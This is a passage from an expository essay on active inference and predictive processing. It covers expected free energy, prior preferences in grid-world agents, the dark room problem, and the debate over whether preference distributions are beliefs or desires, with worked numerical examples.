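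The last condition removes the taxi problem. As β grows, entropy divided by β shrinks towards zero, so in the limit the agent chooses the plan with the higher expected reward. Entropy matters only when two plans have the same expected reward, and the agent then chooses the one that leaves its future states more uncertain. If states are hidden, it instead chooses the one for which the entropy of future states minus ambiguity is greater.

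In the proof, the agent chooses a plan at each finite value of β, and the limit is taken afterward. The commuter chooses the bus at every value. The order matters because at the limit itself, C gives a probability of 1 to being on time, so the bus and the walk both have infinite risk and can't be ranked by it.

An agent that can respond to what happens can do better than one that follows the best fixed sequence of actions. A stricter standard, *Bellman optimality*, requires a rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected future reward from every state at every time. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard active inference method is Bellman optimal when it plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. It adds up scores for complete sequences, including continuations that the agent would abandon once it saw where it was. This is the open-loop planning that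 could lead the commuter to undervalue the departure board.

Sophisticated Inference, the recursive method that did well in the maze with the cue, is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps under the same conditions. In the limit it becomes *backward induction*. The agent finds the best final action for each state it might be in, uses those answers to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. The researchers add that Sophisticated Inference as originally published does not generally estimate states exactly, so it may fall short of the optimum in practice.

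These results answer the objection that active inference cannot reproduce ordinary reward maximisation, but they apply in a limit where the entropy and ambiguity terms, which distinguish expected free energy from expected reward, only break ties. They do not cover an agent whose preference distribution C assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two outcomes.

### Preferring states or preferring observations

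A commuter might want to be on time, which is a state, or want the lobby clock to show that she is on time, which is an observation. If the clock is accurate, the two preferences usually lead to the same behaviour. But a commuter who cares only about the reading would be just as satisfied to arrive late if someone had set the clock back.

In active inference, C can be about either, and a formula relates the two kinds of risk:

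risk over states = risk over observations + average KL divergence of Q(s|o) from C(s|o)

Q(s|o) is what the agent would believe about the state after an observation, and C(s|o) is the corresponding probability in the target distribution. The last term is never negative, so risk over states is at least as large as risk over observations.

To connect preferences over states and observations in this way, theorists normally assume that the target distribution and the agent's model agree about how states produce observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption rules out some preferences over observations. Suppose the lobby clock correctly shows whether the commuter is on time in only 60% of cases. The probability of an "on time" reading is then 0.6 if she is certain to be on time and 0.4 if she is certain to be late. Whatever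 probability she prefers for actually being on time, the matching probability for an "on time" reading has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

In a worked example with these probabilities, Champion and colleagues try a preference of 0.8 for one observation and 0.2 for the other. If x is the corresponding preference for the first state, then

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

The solution is x = 2, which leaves −1 for the second state. Neither number can be a probability, and rescaling them doesn't help. In general, a preference over observations is permitted only if it is a weighted average of the distributions that the individual states produce. This restriction disappears if each state produces its own observation without error, as with an accurate clock.

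Theorists therefore have to choose between two definitions of expected free energy. If they define it as risk over observations plus ambiguity, they can derive all four versions of the formula that Champion and colleagues examine, including the one with information gain, although some derivations give only an upper bound. But the full set of derivations works only for the permitted preferences, and Champion and colleagues found no rigorous justification for this definition in the literature. If theorists instead define it as risk over states plus ambiguity, they can use any preference over states and can justify the definition from the agent's aim of reaching its preferred states, but they can't derive the version with information gain.

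The practical consequences are limited. Champion and colleagues stress that an agent with preferences of only one kind can plan well with the matching formula. A conflict arises when a designer wants both kinds in one agent, or assumes that a result for one formula also holds for the other. Champion and colleagues regard preferences over states as safer in that respect, but not always practical. An agent that learns its own states with a neural network may represent them in a way the designer cannot interpret, but the designer can still specify which observations are good.

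### How to represent not caring

An agent's observations usually include many things it has no preference about. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference (BTAI3MF)*, Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2022) divide observations into groups, give each group its own preference distribution, and add up the risks. Each group therefore needs a distribution, even if the agent is indifferent to the observations in it.

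Giving equal probabilities to outcomes an agent doesn't care about can still affect its choices. Suppose one bus line always uses red buses, while another is equally likely to send a red or a blue one. The commuter doesn't care about the colour, so her C assigns 0.5 to each. The risk is ln 2, or 0.693, for the first line and 0 for the second. If the lines are otherwise alike, she will favour the second because the colour of its buses is harder to predict. For the same reason, looking at the departure board had a risk of 0.131 although she did not care what it showed.

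One solution is to set the preferred distribution for colour equal to the forecast under each plan, which treats having no preference as preferring whatever one predicts. The risk is then zero for both lines, so colour makes no difference. This C changes with the plan, which the general framework of Champion and colleagues allows, although most models keep C fixed. Leaving colour out of the risk term is simpler and gives the same result.

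The reverse is true for a planner that uses cross-entropy. Equal probabilities are neutral because they give both lines a score of 0.693. Setting C equal to the forecast would give the first line 0 and the second 0.693, which penalises the second line for being unpredictable. A designer therefore needs to know which score the planner uses to express indifference.

### Soft and hard goals in a small grid

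Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how the choice of C affects behaviour and learning. Their agents moved around a three-by-three grid with no obstacles, starting in the top left corner with the goal in the bottom right. An agent could see which square it was on, but had to learn what each action did. It also had no record of its past actions and had to infer them from where it had been.

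Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves. With four possible actions there were 256 plans, of which six reached the goal, each combining two moves down with two to the right. The researchers fixed C in advance, although other active inference agents learn it from experience. They varied it in two ways:

- A *hard* goal put nearly all the probability on one square. A *soft* goal spread it over several, with more on squares closer to the goal.
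- With *goal shaping*, C changed at each step and marked out a route through intermediate squares. Without it, C was the same throughout.

This made four kinds of agent. The researchers trained ten of each for 200 episodes.

| Preferences | Success in reaching the goal | Routes learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth onwards | Settled on one |
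| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout | Settled on one |
| Soft, without intermediate goals | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes | Found all six |
| Hard, without intermediate goals | Smaller drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes | Found all six |

Torresan and colleagues report that agents without intermediate goals reached the goal 15% of the time with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. These figures seem to be shares of all time steps. An agent needs four moves to reach the goal, so it can be there for at most one step in five, or 20% of the time. On that reading, agents with soft preferences succeeded in about 75% of episodes and those with hard preferences in about 71%, which is a small difference for ten agents of each kind.

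The agents with intermediate goals succeeded more often but learned less about the grid. They kept to one route and stayed uncertain about what many actions would do elsewhere. The other agents learned more by making more mistakes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this extra knowledge might help if an obstacle blocked one of the routes, but they did not test it.

More surprisingly, the agents without intermediate goals sometimes gave better scores to plans that failed than to plans that reached the goal. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to the way KL divergence treats uncertain forecasts. As an invented example, suppose a hard C gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. An agent that knows a route to the goal is certain that it will spend three steps on other squares before it arrives. Each of those steps has a risk of ln(1/0.01) = 4.61, and the final step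 onto the goal has a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.90. For an unfamiliar plan, the agent might think all nine squares equally likely at every step. The risk is then only 1.91 per step, or 7.62 in total, so the unfamiliar plan scores much better.

This case resembles the taxi and train example, except that the uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance rather than an unreliable service. If the agent used cross-entropy instead, the known route would still score 13.90, but the unfamiliar plan would score 16.41, so the agent would choose the known route. Intermediate goals also solve the problem, because when C favors each square of the route in turn, each step along it has a risk of only 0.08.

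Soft preferences reduced the problem for agents without intermediate goals but caused a different one for agents that had them. Each action in the grid had only one possible result, so once an agent had learned what a plan did, its forecast was concentrated on one square at each step. Such a forecast cannot match a C that is spread over several squares. For agents with intermediate goals, the risks of all the plans settled between 2 and 4 and did not clearly separate plans that reached the goal from plans that did not.

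The agents often succeeded anyway because they chose each action by its total probability across all plans, rather than following the plan with the best score. All six successful plans began by moving down or right, so together they could outweigh a failing plan that scored better than any one of them. Each plan's probability also depended on its free energy, as well as its expected free energy, and the free energy counted against unfamiliar plans. When these corrections were not enough, the agents made wrong moves, to which Torresan and colleagues attribute the drops in performance. A failed attempt still taught the agent where an unfamiliar plan led, which made the forecast for that plan less uncertain the next time.

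## Can a system act by expecting what it wants?

The planners described so far keep forecasts and preferences apart, even when both are probabilities. Some theorists propose a simpler design, in which an agent has only predictions and acts to make some of them come true. This can work well for controlling movement, but it can also give the agent a mistaken picture of the present, and it doesn't easily explain how people act on predictions they hope are wrong.

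### Moving to make a prediction true

The proposal comes from *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and responds to *prediction errors*, the differences between what it predicts and what it senses. The brain can remove an error by revising the prediction or by moving the body so that the sensation matches the prediction.

On a more traditional account, a woman raises her arm when her brain sends her muscles a command. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the alternative, in which her brain predicts how her arm would feel if it were raised. Her arm is still at her side, so the prediction is wrong. Reflex arcs, the nerve circuits behind automatic responses such as the knee jerk, then contract her muscles until her arm feels as predicted. The same account covers longer actions, such as walking to the cafeteria, which she does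 by predicting what she will see, hear and feel on the way.

If her brain fully trusted the first sensations, it would conclude that her arm was at her side and drop the prediction. The weight each signal gets depends on its *precision*, the inverse of its variance. Until the arm has moved, the brain treats the error as imprecise, so the prediction lasts long enough for the movement to fulfil it.

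An *optimistic prior* is a prediction of a favourable outcome held firmly enough that the agent acts to make it true. *Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, gives the example of an animal that predicts adequate blood glucose throughout a famine. The prediction keeps failing, and the animal can reduce the error by looking for food. If it learned to predict low glucose instead, it would have no error to act on.

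### Twenty degrees predicted, fifteen measured

A heating system can show what this does to an agent's estimate of the present. Suppose the system predicts that a room is at 20°C and its sensor reads 15°C. If the uncertainty in both is Gaussian (it follows the normal bell curve), the Bayesian estimate is an average weighted by precision. With a precision of 4 for the prediction and 1 for the sensor, the estimate is

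(4 × 20 + 1 × 15) / (4 + 1) = 19

With the weights reversed, the estimate is 16. The heater then works to close the gap between the estimate and the reading. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) uses a formula for action in which the strength of the push depends on this gap multiplied by the sensor's precision.

| Precision of prediction | Precision of sensor | Estimate | Gap between estimate and reading | Push to heat |
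|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 19°C | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 16°C | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 16°C | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the two precisions changes the system's belief but not how strongly it heats. A designer could weaken the heating by making the prediction less precise and keeping the sensor's precision the same, as in the last row.

In all three cases, a powerful enough heater would eventually bring the room to 20°C, where the error disappears. But if the system also learns from its readings, it will lower its prediction, and once it predicts 15°C it will stop heating. A more precise prediction takes longer to shift, which gives the heater more time to warm the room.

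The drawback is a false belief, since the first system's estimate is four degrees too high if the sensor is right. The system is also overconfident, because the two precisions add up to 5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.45 degrees. An estimate of 19°C would be reasonable if the room stayed within about half a degree of 20°C most of the time. But it is distorted if the prediction was given a precision of 4 only to drive the heater strongly. If the boiler breaks down, the system will go on estimating 19°C for as long as it keeps its prediction.

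Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that beliefs formed in this way mix optimism with evidence, and they call the mixture optimal, which is true only if the precisions are right. They add that an agent's expectations must be realistic enough, because an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence in its predictions.

Defenders of the single-state view can limit how much an agent must get wrong, for example by confining its optimistic predictions to the senses that control movement. Van de Cruys and colleagues give precise predictions about the body's own position a special role in producing action. Someone reaching for a thermostat would then have to be wrong only about where her hand is, and only for a moment. She could still feel that the room was cold.

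Another option is to put the two predictions at separate levels of the model. A lower level could estimate that the room is at 15°C now, while a higher level predicts 20°C in an hour. This removes the error about the present, but the system may now be wrong about the future. If the boiler is unreliable, the system also needs an unbiased forecast of the temperature in an hour, and it cannot use the 20°C prediction as that forecast.

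The brain could also briefly give the senses less weight, as in the account of the raised arm. If the heating system lowered its sensor's precision from 1 to 0.1, its estimate would rise to about 19.9°C and be even more wrong while the system acted. That may do little harm during a half-second arm movement, but a room can take an hour to warm up. In the formula above, the push to heat would also fall from 4 to about 0.5, so the heater would have to respond to the unweighted gap instead.

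### A car that expects to reach the top

Friston and colleagues tested the mechanism in simulations and argued that it could work without reward, value or utility. In the first simulation, they gave an agent a model that predicted it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats. In the agent's actual surroundings, an object left alone came to rest. But the prediction was so precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, that the agent pushed itself along the path anyway. When the researchers applied an outside force, the agent hardly left its course. When they turned off its ability to act, it drifted around the resting point.

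The second simulation was the mountain-car problem, a standard test for methods that learn from reward. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly. It has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum from coming down.

The researchers first added forces that carried any car in the landscape to the parking place by this route. For 16 trials, they turned off the agent's ability to act and pushed it at random so that it experienced different positions and speeds. The agent learned how a car moves under these forces. The researchers then removed the forces, turned off learning, and let the agent act. It still predicted the motion it had learned, and it accelerated to make its actual motion match. It backed away from the goal, gained speed, climbed the hill and stayed there.

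It did the same in a simulated wind. The agent expected no wind, and its actions cancelled the wind's effect so completely that it perceived none. This is the heating system's mistake, but here it was useful, because the car stayed on course as a result of the agent not adjusting its beliefs to the wind.

The researchers then made the learned predictions less precise in stages. At first the car rocked back and forth, building up more momentum than it needed. As precision fell further, it wavered at the bottom of the valley and eventually settled there under gravity. Friston and colleagues compared this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease and suggested that dopamine may encode precision in the brain.

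The simulation is good evidence that an agent can carry out a difficult movement by predicting it. The agent had no reward signal and did not have to calculate the long-term value of every position and speed, as standard methods do. The simulation is weaker evidence that an agent can do without preferences. The researchers started from a "desired" distribution over positions and speeds, then adjusted the forces in the training landscape until the cars roughly matched it. They also switched off action during training and learning during the test, which determined when the agent revised its predictions and when it acted on them. If the agent had kept learning on the real hill, it might have come to predict that cars roll to the bottom. The agent also did not compare plans, because it had learned only one way for the car to move.

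### Desires as predictions

The philosopher Andy Clark extends the idea from movement to desire in general. He describes perception, thought and action as products of a single process of inference, and a desire as a prediction about what acting would bring. Someone who wants a glass of water predicts the sensations of reaching for it and drinking it, precisely enough to start the movements. Van de Cruys and colleagues, who include Clark, cite his paper *Beyond desire?* (2020) for the claim that there is no essential difference between desires and predictions.

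On one account, direction of fit can change. For example, a child might see herself as brilliant at mathematics. At first this prediction works like a goal, and she tries to live up to it. When she discovers that she is not very good at the subject, she lowers her expectations to fit the evidence, as she would with a belief. How firmly she holds the prediction depends partly on how confident she is that she can make it true.

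Some predictions about the body are precise from birth. Others become precise through habit, or because a child adopts what parents and friends expect of her. On this account, a hunger striker goes without food because her political or moral expectations have temporarily become more precise than those about her body.

The theory is attractive mainly because it might explain where goals come from. Van de Cruys and colleagues object that it is nearly circular for a psychologist to say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. Predictive processing can instead describe how a person learned to predict that she would give, and how that prediction became precise enough to act on. But a theory that separates beliefs from desires can also allow people to learn to want something or to stop wanting it, as when a fair-weather fan stops caring whether a losing team wins.

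Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend a related view. They call the predictions that take priority over others "first priors", and argue that feelings help adjust precision as circumstances change. This gives emotion a clearer role in motivation, but it also sets apart a special class of predictions that serve many of the functions of desires. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes them desires.

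### Why not stay in a dark room?

An agent that acts only to make its predictions come true might seem to do best where everything is easy to predict. Critics call this the *dark room problem*.

This idea is usually stated in terms of *surprise*, a measure of how improbable an observation is. Surprise is −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to the observation. It is also the lowest value that variational free energy can reach for that observation. For the queue at the bus stop, that value is 0.446. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* holds that living things survive by keeping free energy low, and with it their average surprise.

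In their 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues reported that people who heard this always asked whether they should close their eyes or find a dark room and stay there. They replied that that is a fair description of going to bed, but it cannot last, because a person who stays in bed will eventually have the surprising experience of being dehydrated or short of glucose.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates the question as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston's main reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on what it senses. Suppose a person's model gives darkness and silence a probability of 0.01 at any moment. The signal in a dark room never changes, so its entropy is zero, but its surprise for this person is −ln 0.01, or 4.61,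 at every moment. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise is only 0.01. The person therefore leaves the room and the cave animal stays. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, published under the same title, makes much the same reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who has restated the objection.

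Thornton worries that this answer can explain too much. He imagines robots that film football matches and minimise surprise, but calculate probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine texture and wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. All three reduce their surprise, so an observer who knows only that a robot does this can predict very little about its behaviour.

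Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark doubts that the principle singles out one model, because many kinds of animal live successfully in the same wood and it is unclear what would make one of them the best. He agrees that the dark room does not attract creatures with human expectations, but thinks accidents of evolution and culture may explain much about how people came to have those expectations.

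Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that solutions based on the brain's predictive machinery either fail to fit the evidence or require calculations that no brain could carry out. The free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real creatures.

Speed is part of the difficulty. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, points out that a person who meets a lion cannot wait for her errors to shrink in the long run. If an error signal shows only that something is wrong, the brain needs many guesses to find the right answer. A signal detailed enough to give the answer at once takes up as much capacity as the sensation itself. Klein quotes a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Friston had cited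 the same paper in the 2012 debate to support the idea that a good controller must be a model of its world. The two points are compatible, since a heating system with a good model can switch on before a cold night, when there is no error yet to correct. To do so, it needs a forecast of the temperature as well as a target.

### Do optimism and curiosity solve the problem?

In a 2020 paper that drew replies from two groups, Sun and Firestone revived the dark room problem and argued that the standard answer to it risks being trivial. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they will not stay in them, the theory seems only to restate what they do.

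Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that people optimistically predict that they will be fed, healthy and active, and that these predictions fail in a dark room. They also argue that the theory is testable, because once a scientist has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising prediction error over the long term.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, emphasised exploration because an agent that leaves the room may meet more surprises at first but learns things that help it avoid surprise later. The agent therefore minimises expected free energy, a score that favours information, and Seth and colleagues say that this preference arises naturally from the mathematics. Yet three of the four researchers had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that it does not. If that earlier argument is right,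 curiosity may still get people out of dark rooms, but the wish to avoid surprise does not explain their curiosity.

Neither reply satisfies Sun and Firestone in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature comfortable. All the body's predictions come true there, but few people would want to stay. A defender can add that people also predict seeing their friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone object that such predictions count as optimistic only because people want those things. An ascetic might be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation, but we can't know this without first knowing what she desires. They doubt that evolution can determine which predictions count as optimistic, because the ascetic does not simply follow her evolved drives.

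This objection is less damaging if "optimistic" is only an outsider's label. The brain needs to hold the prediction precisely enough to act on it, but doesn't need to classify it as optimistic. A scientist then has to find out which predictions a person holds this precisely, without inferring them from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, conclude that predictive processing is a modelling tool with unlimited freedom to fit what it describes, rather than a unifying theory. Seth and colleagues also call the free energy principle a framework, and say its value lies in the testable models it inspires. Belief-desire psychology has a similar weakness, as Sun and Firestone acknowledge, because one can invent a suitable desire for almost any action.

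Curiosity also fails to explain much of human behaviour. People replay favourite songs they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may take a trip she has always wanted to take, although she has little time left to use what she learns. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. Sun and Firestone add that the reply leaves the length of the long run undefined. The right action for the agent could differ over a day, a lifetime and the history of a species.

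### Predictions people hope are wrong

Sun and Firestone's other objection is harder to answer. A woman going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash than usual and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. Belief-desire psychology explains this easily, because she believes she will drink too much and wants not to.

On the single-state view, a person's prediction that she will eat leads her to eat, because going without food produces an error that eating removes. By the same reasoning, a prediction that she will drink too much should lead her to do so, because staying sober would produce an error that drinking would remove. Warning her friends should make things worse, since they would then predict it too and could reduce their own errors by encouraging her. But people often try to prevent what they predict. Investors who expect a crash don't try to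 cause one, and voters who expect their candidate to lose don't start campaigning for the other side.

Sun and Firestone consider two replies. The first is that the woman is mistaken about her own predictions and doesn't really expect to drink too much. But she has told her friends what she expects and left her money at home because of it, so she would have to be remarkably ignorant of her own mind. The second is that her real prediction is "either I will drink too much or I will prevent it". A theorist would then have to explain why she acts to fulfil the second half and not the first. This reply also doesn't fit the investor, who may expect a crash without predicting that she will do anything about it.

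A third reply appeals to precision. The woman might predict both that she will drink too much and that she will go home sober, and hold the second prediction more precisely. But Van de Cruys and colleagues link precision to an agent's confidence that she can reach the predicted state, and this woman is more confident that she will drink too much, so that prediction should guide her actions. If precision instead reflects how much an outcome matters to her, the theory can explain why she leaves her cash at home, but precision then plays the role of utility. Van de Cruys and colleagues also suggest that an agent's model includes expectations about when to act on an error and when to revise a prediction. Her model could then mark sobriety as something to bring about and drunkenness as something only to foresee, but the theory was meant to avoid that distinction.

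An active inference planner with a separate preference distribution avoids the problem. Suppose such a planner forecasts a 0.3 chance of staying sober if she takes her usual amount of cash and 0.7 if she takes less, and her preference distribution, C, gives 0.9 to staying sober. The risk is 1.033 for the first plan and 0.154 for the second, so she takes less cash. Her forecast of drinking too much counts against the first plan and does not lead her to fulfil it. She can still expect a 0.3 chance of drinking too much under the plan she chooses.

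## Is the preference in such a model a belief or a desire?

An active inference planner can expect one outcome and prefer another. Many theorists nevertheless describe its preference distribution, C, as a kind of belief, which fits the mathematics because C is a set of probabilities. But in most models C behaves like a desire, because it guides the agent's choices and does not change when the agent learns about its world. Whether C is a belief or a desire therefore depends largely on what can change it.

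### Why call it a belief?

Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston write in their 2022 textbook *Active Inference* that an agent using expected free energy has an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences (Junker and colleagues quote the passage). Preferring a course of action then means believing that one will take it and encounter its results. They admit that this seems strange to anyone used to reinforcement learning, which keeps value and belief separate.

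Biology provides one reason for the claim. People survive only if their body temperature stays close to 37°C, so an accurate model of what they sense would give that temperature a high probability. The same probability can serve as a target. When Friston and five colleagues introduced expected free energy in 2015, they defined preferred outcomes as those that an agent, before considering its present situation, expects its behaviour to bring about.

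The other reason to treat preferences as beliefs is economy, since approximate Bayesian inference would then explain choice as well as perception. Yon and colleagues acknowledge this attraction, though they oppose merging beliefs and desires. The same mathematics describes any plausible biological system, from a bacterium to a birch tree, as behaving as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings.

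The claim is harder to apply to a particular morning. The commuter choosing between the bus and walking had a C of 0.9 for being on time, but her overall forecast was 0.5. If both figures were beliefs about whether she would be on time that day, they would contradict each other. A defender can reply that C describes what usually happens to someone like her, but then a year of late arrivals should lower C, and most models have no rule for lowering it.

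Part of the disagreement is about the word "belief". Junker and colleagues point out that in Bayesian modelling the word means only a probability distribution over a set of states. Such a distribution can work like an ordinary belief or like a desire, depending on how the rest of the model uses it.

### Can one state do both jobs?

Yon and colleagues argue that a single state cannot easily be both a belief and a desire. Suppose a woman reaches for a mug. If her brain starts the movement by predicting that her hand is already at the mug, the same state cannot also represent the hand at her side, so her brain has to discount what it senses until the hand arrives. Yet people can monitor a reach while they make it and correct it if something disturbs it.

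The heating system had the same trade-off, because giving more weight to its prediction meant giving less to its sensor. A prediction firm enough to drive action therefore responds too little to evidence to be a good belief.

A defender could say that the woman discounts only the feeling in her arm and still trusts her eyes. That would let her correct the reach, but she would then have one representation of where her hand is and another of where it should go. Yon and colleagues would accept this, since they allow that some levels of the nervous system may not separate belief-like from desire-like information and object only to the idea that no level separates them.

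They also cite people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who can feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect. This would be puzzling if an urge were a prediction of the action's result, but less so if the person predicts only the action itself. The example therefore counts against some single-state theories more than others.

Yon and colleagues suggested that newer models could restore the distinction between belief and desire by separating predictions about the world from predictions about possible actions. They wrote in 2020 that theorists had not done this. Junker and colleagues think the models have contained the distinction since 2015, even though their designers kept describing everything as belief.

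### Two theories under one name

Junker and colleagues divide predictive processing into two theories. In *optimistic predictive processing*, optimistic priors alone motivate the agent, as in the simulated car. *Preference predictive processing* adds a separate set of preferred outcomes, and includes the planners that use expected free energy.

The main example is an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. At first it doesn't know what colour each part of its world is. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly learns to expect blue wherever it goes. The tables that describe its world, A and B, now reflect what it has found, while its preferences, C, still favour red.

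An example with invented numbers shows why the unchanged preference matters. Suppose C gives 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue, and the agent forecasts blue with a probability of 0.99 everywhere it can go. Every plan then has a risk of 2.22, so the agent's preference gives it no reason to choose one plan over another. If a door appears and the agent thinks red and blue are equally likely on the other side, the risk of going through is only 0.51. The agent goes through the door because it still wants red, although it has never seen any.

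Persistence alone would not make C a desire. The simulated car also kept its predictions when the wind blew against it, and those predictions made it misperceive the wind. The red-preferring agent accurately forecasts blue while still preferring red, which an agent with only one prediction about colour could not do.

Junker and colleagues give two conditions for treating C as a desire. The agent must use C as the standard for choosing plans, and any rule for changing it must be independent of the rules for changing beliefs about the world. The usual models clearly meet the first condition, but they meet the second partly by default, because researchers have written much less about how C should change than about how A and B should.

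The two theories also explain self-control differently. In the optimistic theory, a dieter who turns down cake has to predict firmly that she will not eat it. In the preference theory, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy her taste for rich food and still choose the plan that fits her diet.

Junker and colleagues think ties are another problem for the optimistic theory. In the traditional example, Buridan's ass stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose either. Similarly, if an agent's predictions of going left and going right are equally precise, it is unclear what would make it move. One answer is that random noise in the brain breaks the tie, but Junker and colleagues object that the options would then no longer be equal. This objection is not convincing, because noise could affect which option the agent takes without affecting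 how it values either, as when someone tosses a coin. Ties are also a problem for some belief-desire theories, whose critics add intentions as a third kind of state to break them.

### Does the free energy principle make the difference disappear?

Someone who accepts the free energy principle could reply that the separate C is only a convenience for the modeller. On this view, there is really only a system that keeps itself going and appears to predict its surroundings, and goals, rewards and desires are just ways of talking about it. Friston has at times defended this position, which philosophers call a "desert landscape" because it contains so few kinds of mental state. If the position is right, neither version of predictive processing contains real desires.

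Junker and colleagues answer that this depends on what the free energy principle means. It may be a claim about mechanism, namely that anything that persists does so by minimising free energy. A theorist would then also have to show that no such mechanism can contain desires to reach the desert landscape. Alternatively, the principle may mean only that one can describe anything that persists *as if* it minimised free energy. That description could apply to a rock, an oil drop and a person, whose workings have little in common, and it leaves open whether the person has desires.

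This is a good reply to the claim that the principle rules desires out. It doesn't show that the principle supports them, since we can learn little about a mind from a description that also fits an oil drop. The models of planning are better evidence, because they estimate the present and choose plans by separate calculations. A researcher can use those models without accepting the principle.

### Learning what to want

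Changes in preference are a harder test for the theory that predictions alone explain action. In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein presents this as a dilemma. Predictions that drive action have to be hard to revise, or the agent would revise them instead of acting. But people also learn that something they used to pursue is no longer worth having, so the same predictions have to be open to revision.

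Junker and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a woman whose behaviour depends on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has drunk on 9 of the 10 occasions when she was thirsty, which gives her prediction a probability of 0.9. She then spends time in a desert, where she is thirsty ten times and has nothing to drink. If she treats these occasions as evidence, the probability falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and her motive to look for water weakens when she most needs water.

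If she had drunk on 9,000 of 10,000 past occasions, that problem would be solved, because ten more days without a drink would only lower the probability of drinking to 0.899. But suppose she then learns that the tap water is contaminated and avoids it ten times. She would again predict drinking with a probability of 0.899, and this prediction would still make her more likely to drink from the tap.

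She could instead predict that she will drink when thirsty unless the water is contaminated. She would then need further exceptions for water that belongs to someone else, for the hours before an operation, and so on. Klein doubts that anyone's beliefs contain all these conditions, or that people are born with expectations that suit almost every situation they might meet.

The case is easier to explain if desire is separate from belief, because the woman can keep her beliefs about her habits and come to prefer bottled water. She may not even need a new preference. If she wants to quench her thirst without falling ill, she only has to change her forecast of what tap water would do. The contaminated water is therefore not a clear example of learning a value. A better example would be a person who tires of a song she used to love, although it sounds exactly as she expects.

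Junker and colleagues describe simulations from 2021 in which Sajid and colleagues tested whether C can be learned in the same way as the rest of the model. The agent began with no preferences and explored until it had learned what to expect in each place. It then learned preferences by Bayesian updating. In effect, it counted how often it met each outcome and preferred the most frequent ones. As its preferences became clearer, it explored less and began to seek out what it had learned to prefer.

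This gives an agent goals without a designer having to specify them, but the goals may be bad. In environments where the agent met obstacles more often than the goal, it came to prefer the obstacles and sought them out. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can lead to poor strategies.

Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a diner in an Italian village with one restaurant. He cannot read the menu and doesn't know what he likes, so at first he orders a different dish every night. Once he has tried them all, he starts choosing at random and counting his choices. By chance he has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. He takes this as a sign that he prefers it, orders it more often, and so adds to the evidence. Eventually he concludes that he is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and he eats it for the rest of his life.

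The story leaves out whether he enjoyed the meals. People can often tell from one mouthful that they dislike a dish, and they can get sick of a dish they have eaten every day. Some preferences, such as the aversion to pain, do not seem to need learning. People do sometimes come to want what they are used to, but the counting rule would make this the only way to acquire a preference.

It would also change the outcome in the example of the red-preferring agent. Suppose that agent starts with counts of 9 for red and 1 for blue, which give a C of 0.9 and 0.1, and then sees blue 90 times. Its counts become 9 and 91, so C is now 0.09 for red and 0.91 for blue. When the door appears, staying has a risk of 0.06 and going through has a risk of 0.56, so the agent stays. Its preference is still in a separate table, but it ends up close to the forecast because both learn from the same evidence in the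 same way.

Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need a learning rule that is not Bayesian, such as one from reinforcement learning. That may be too strong, because the diner could use Bayesian updating to learn which dishes he enjoys if his evidence were how each meal tasted rather than how often he ordered it. But he would then need something that marked some tastes as better than others, and this would function as a reward. The counting rule goes wrong because it relies on how often something has happened, which doesn't show whether it was worth having.

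### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

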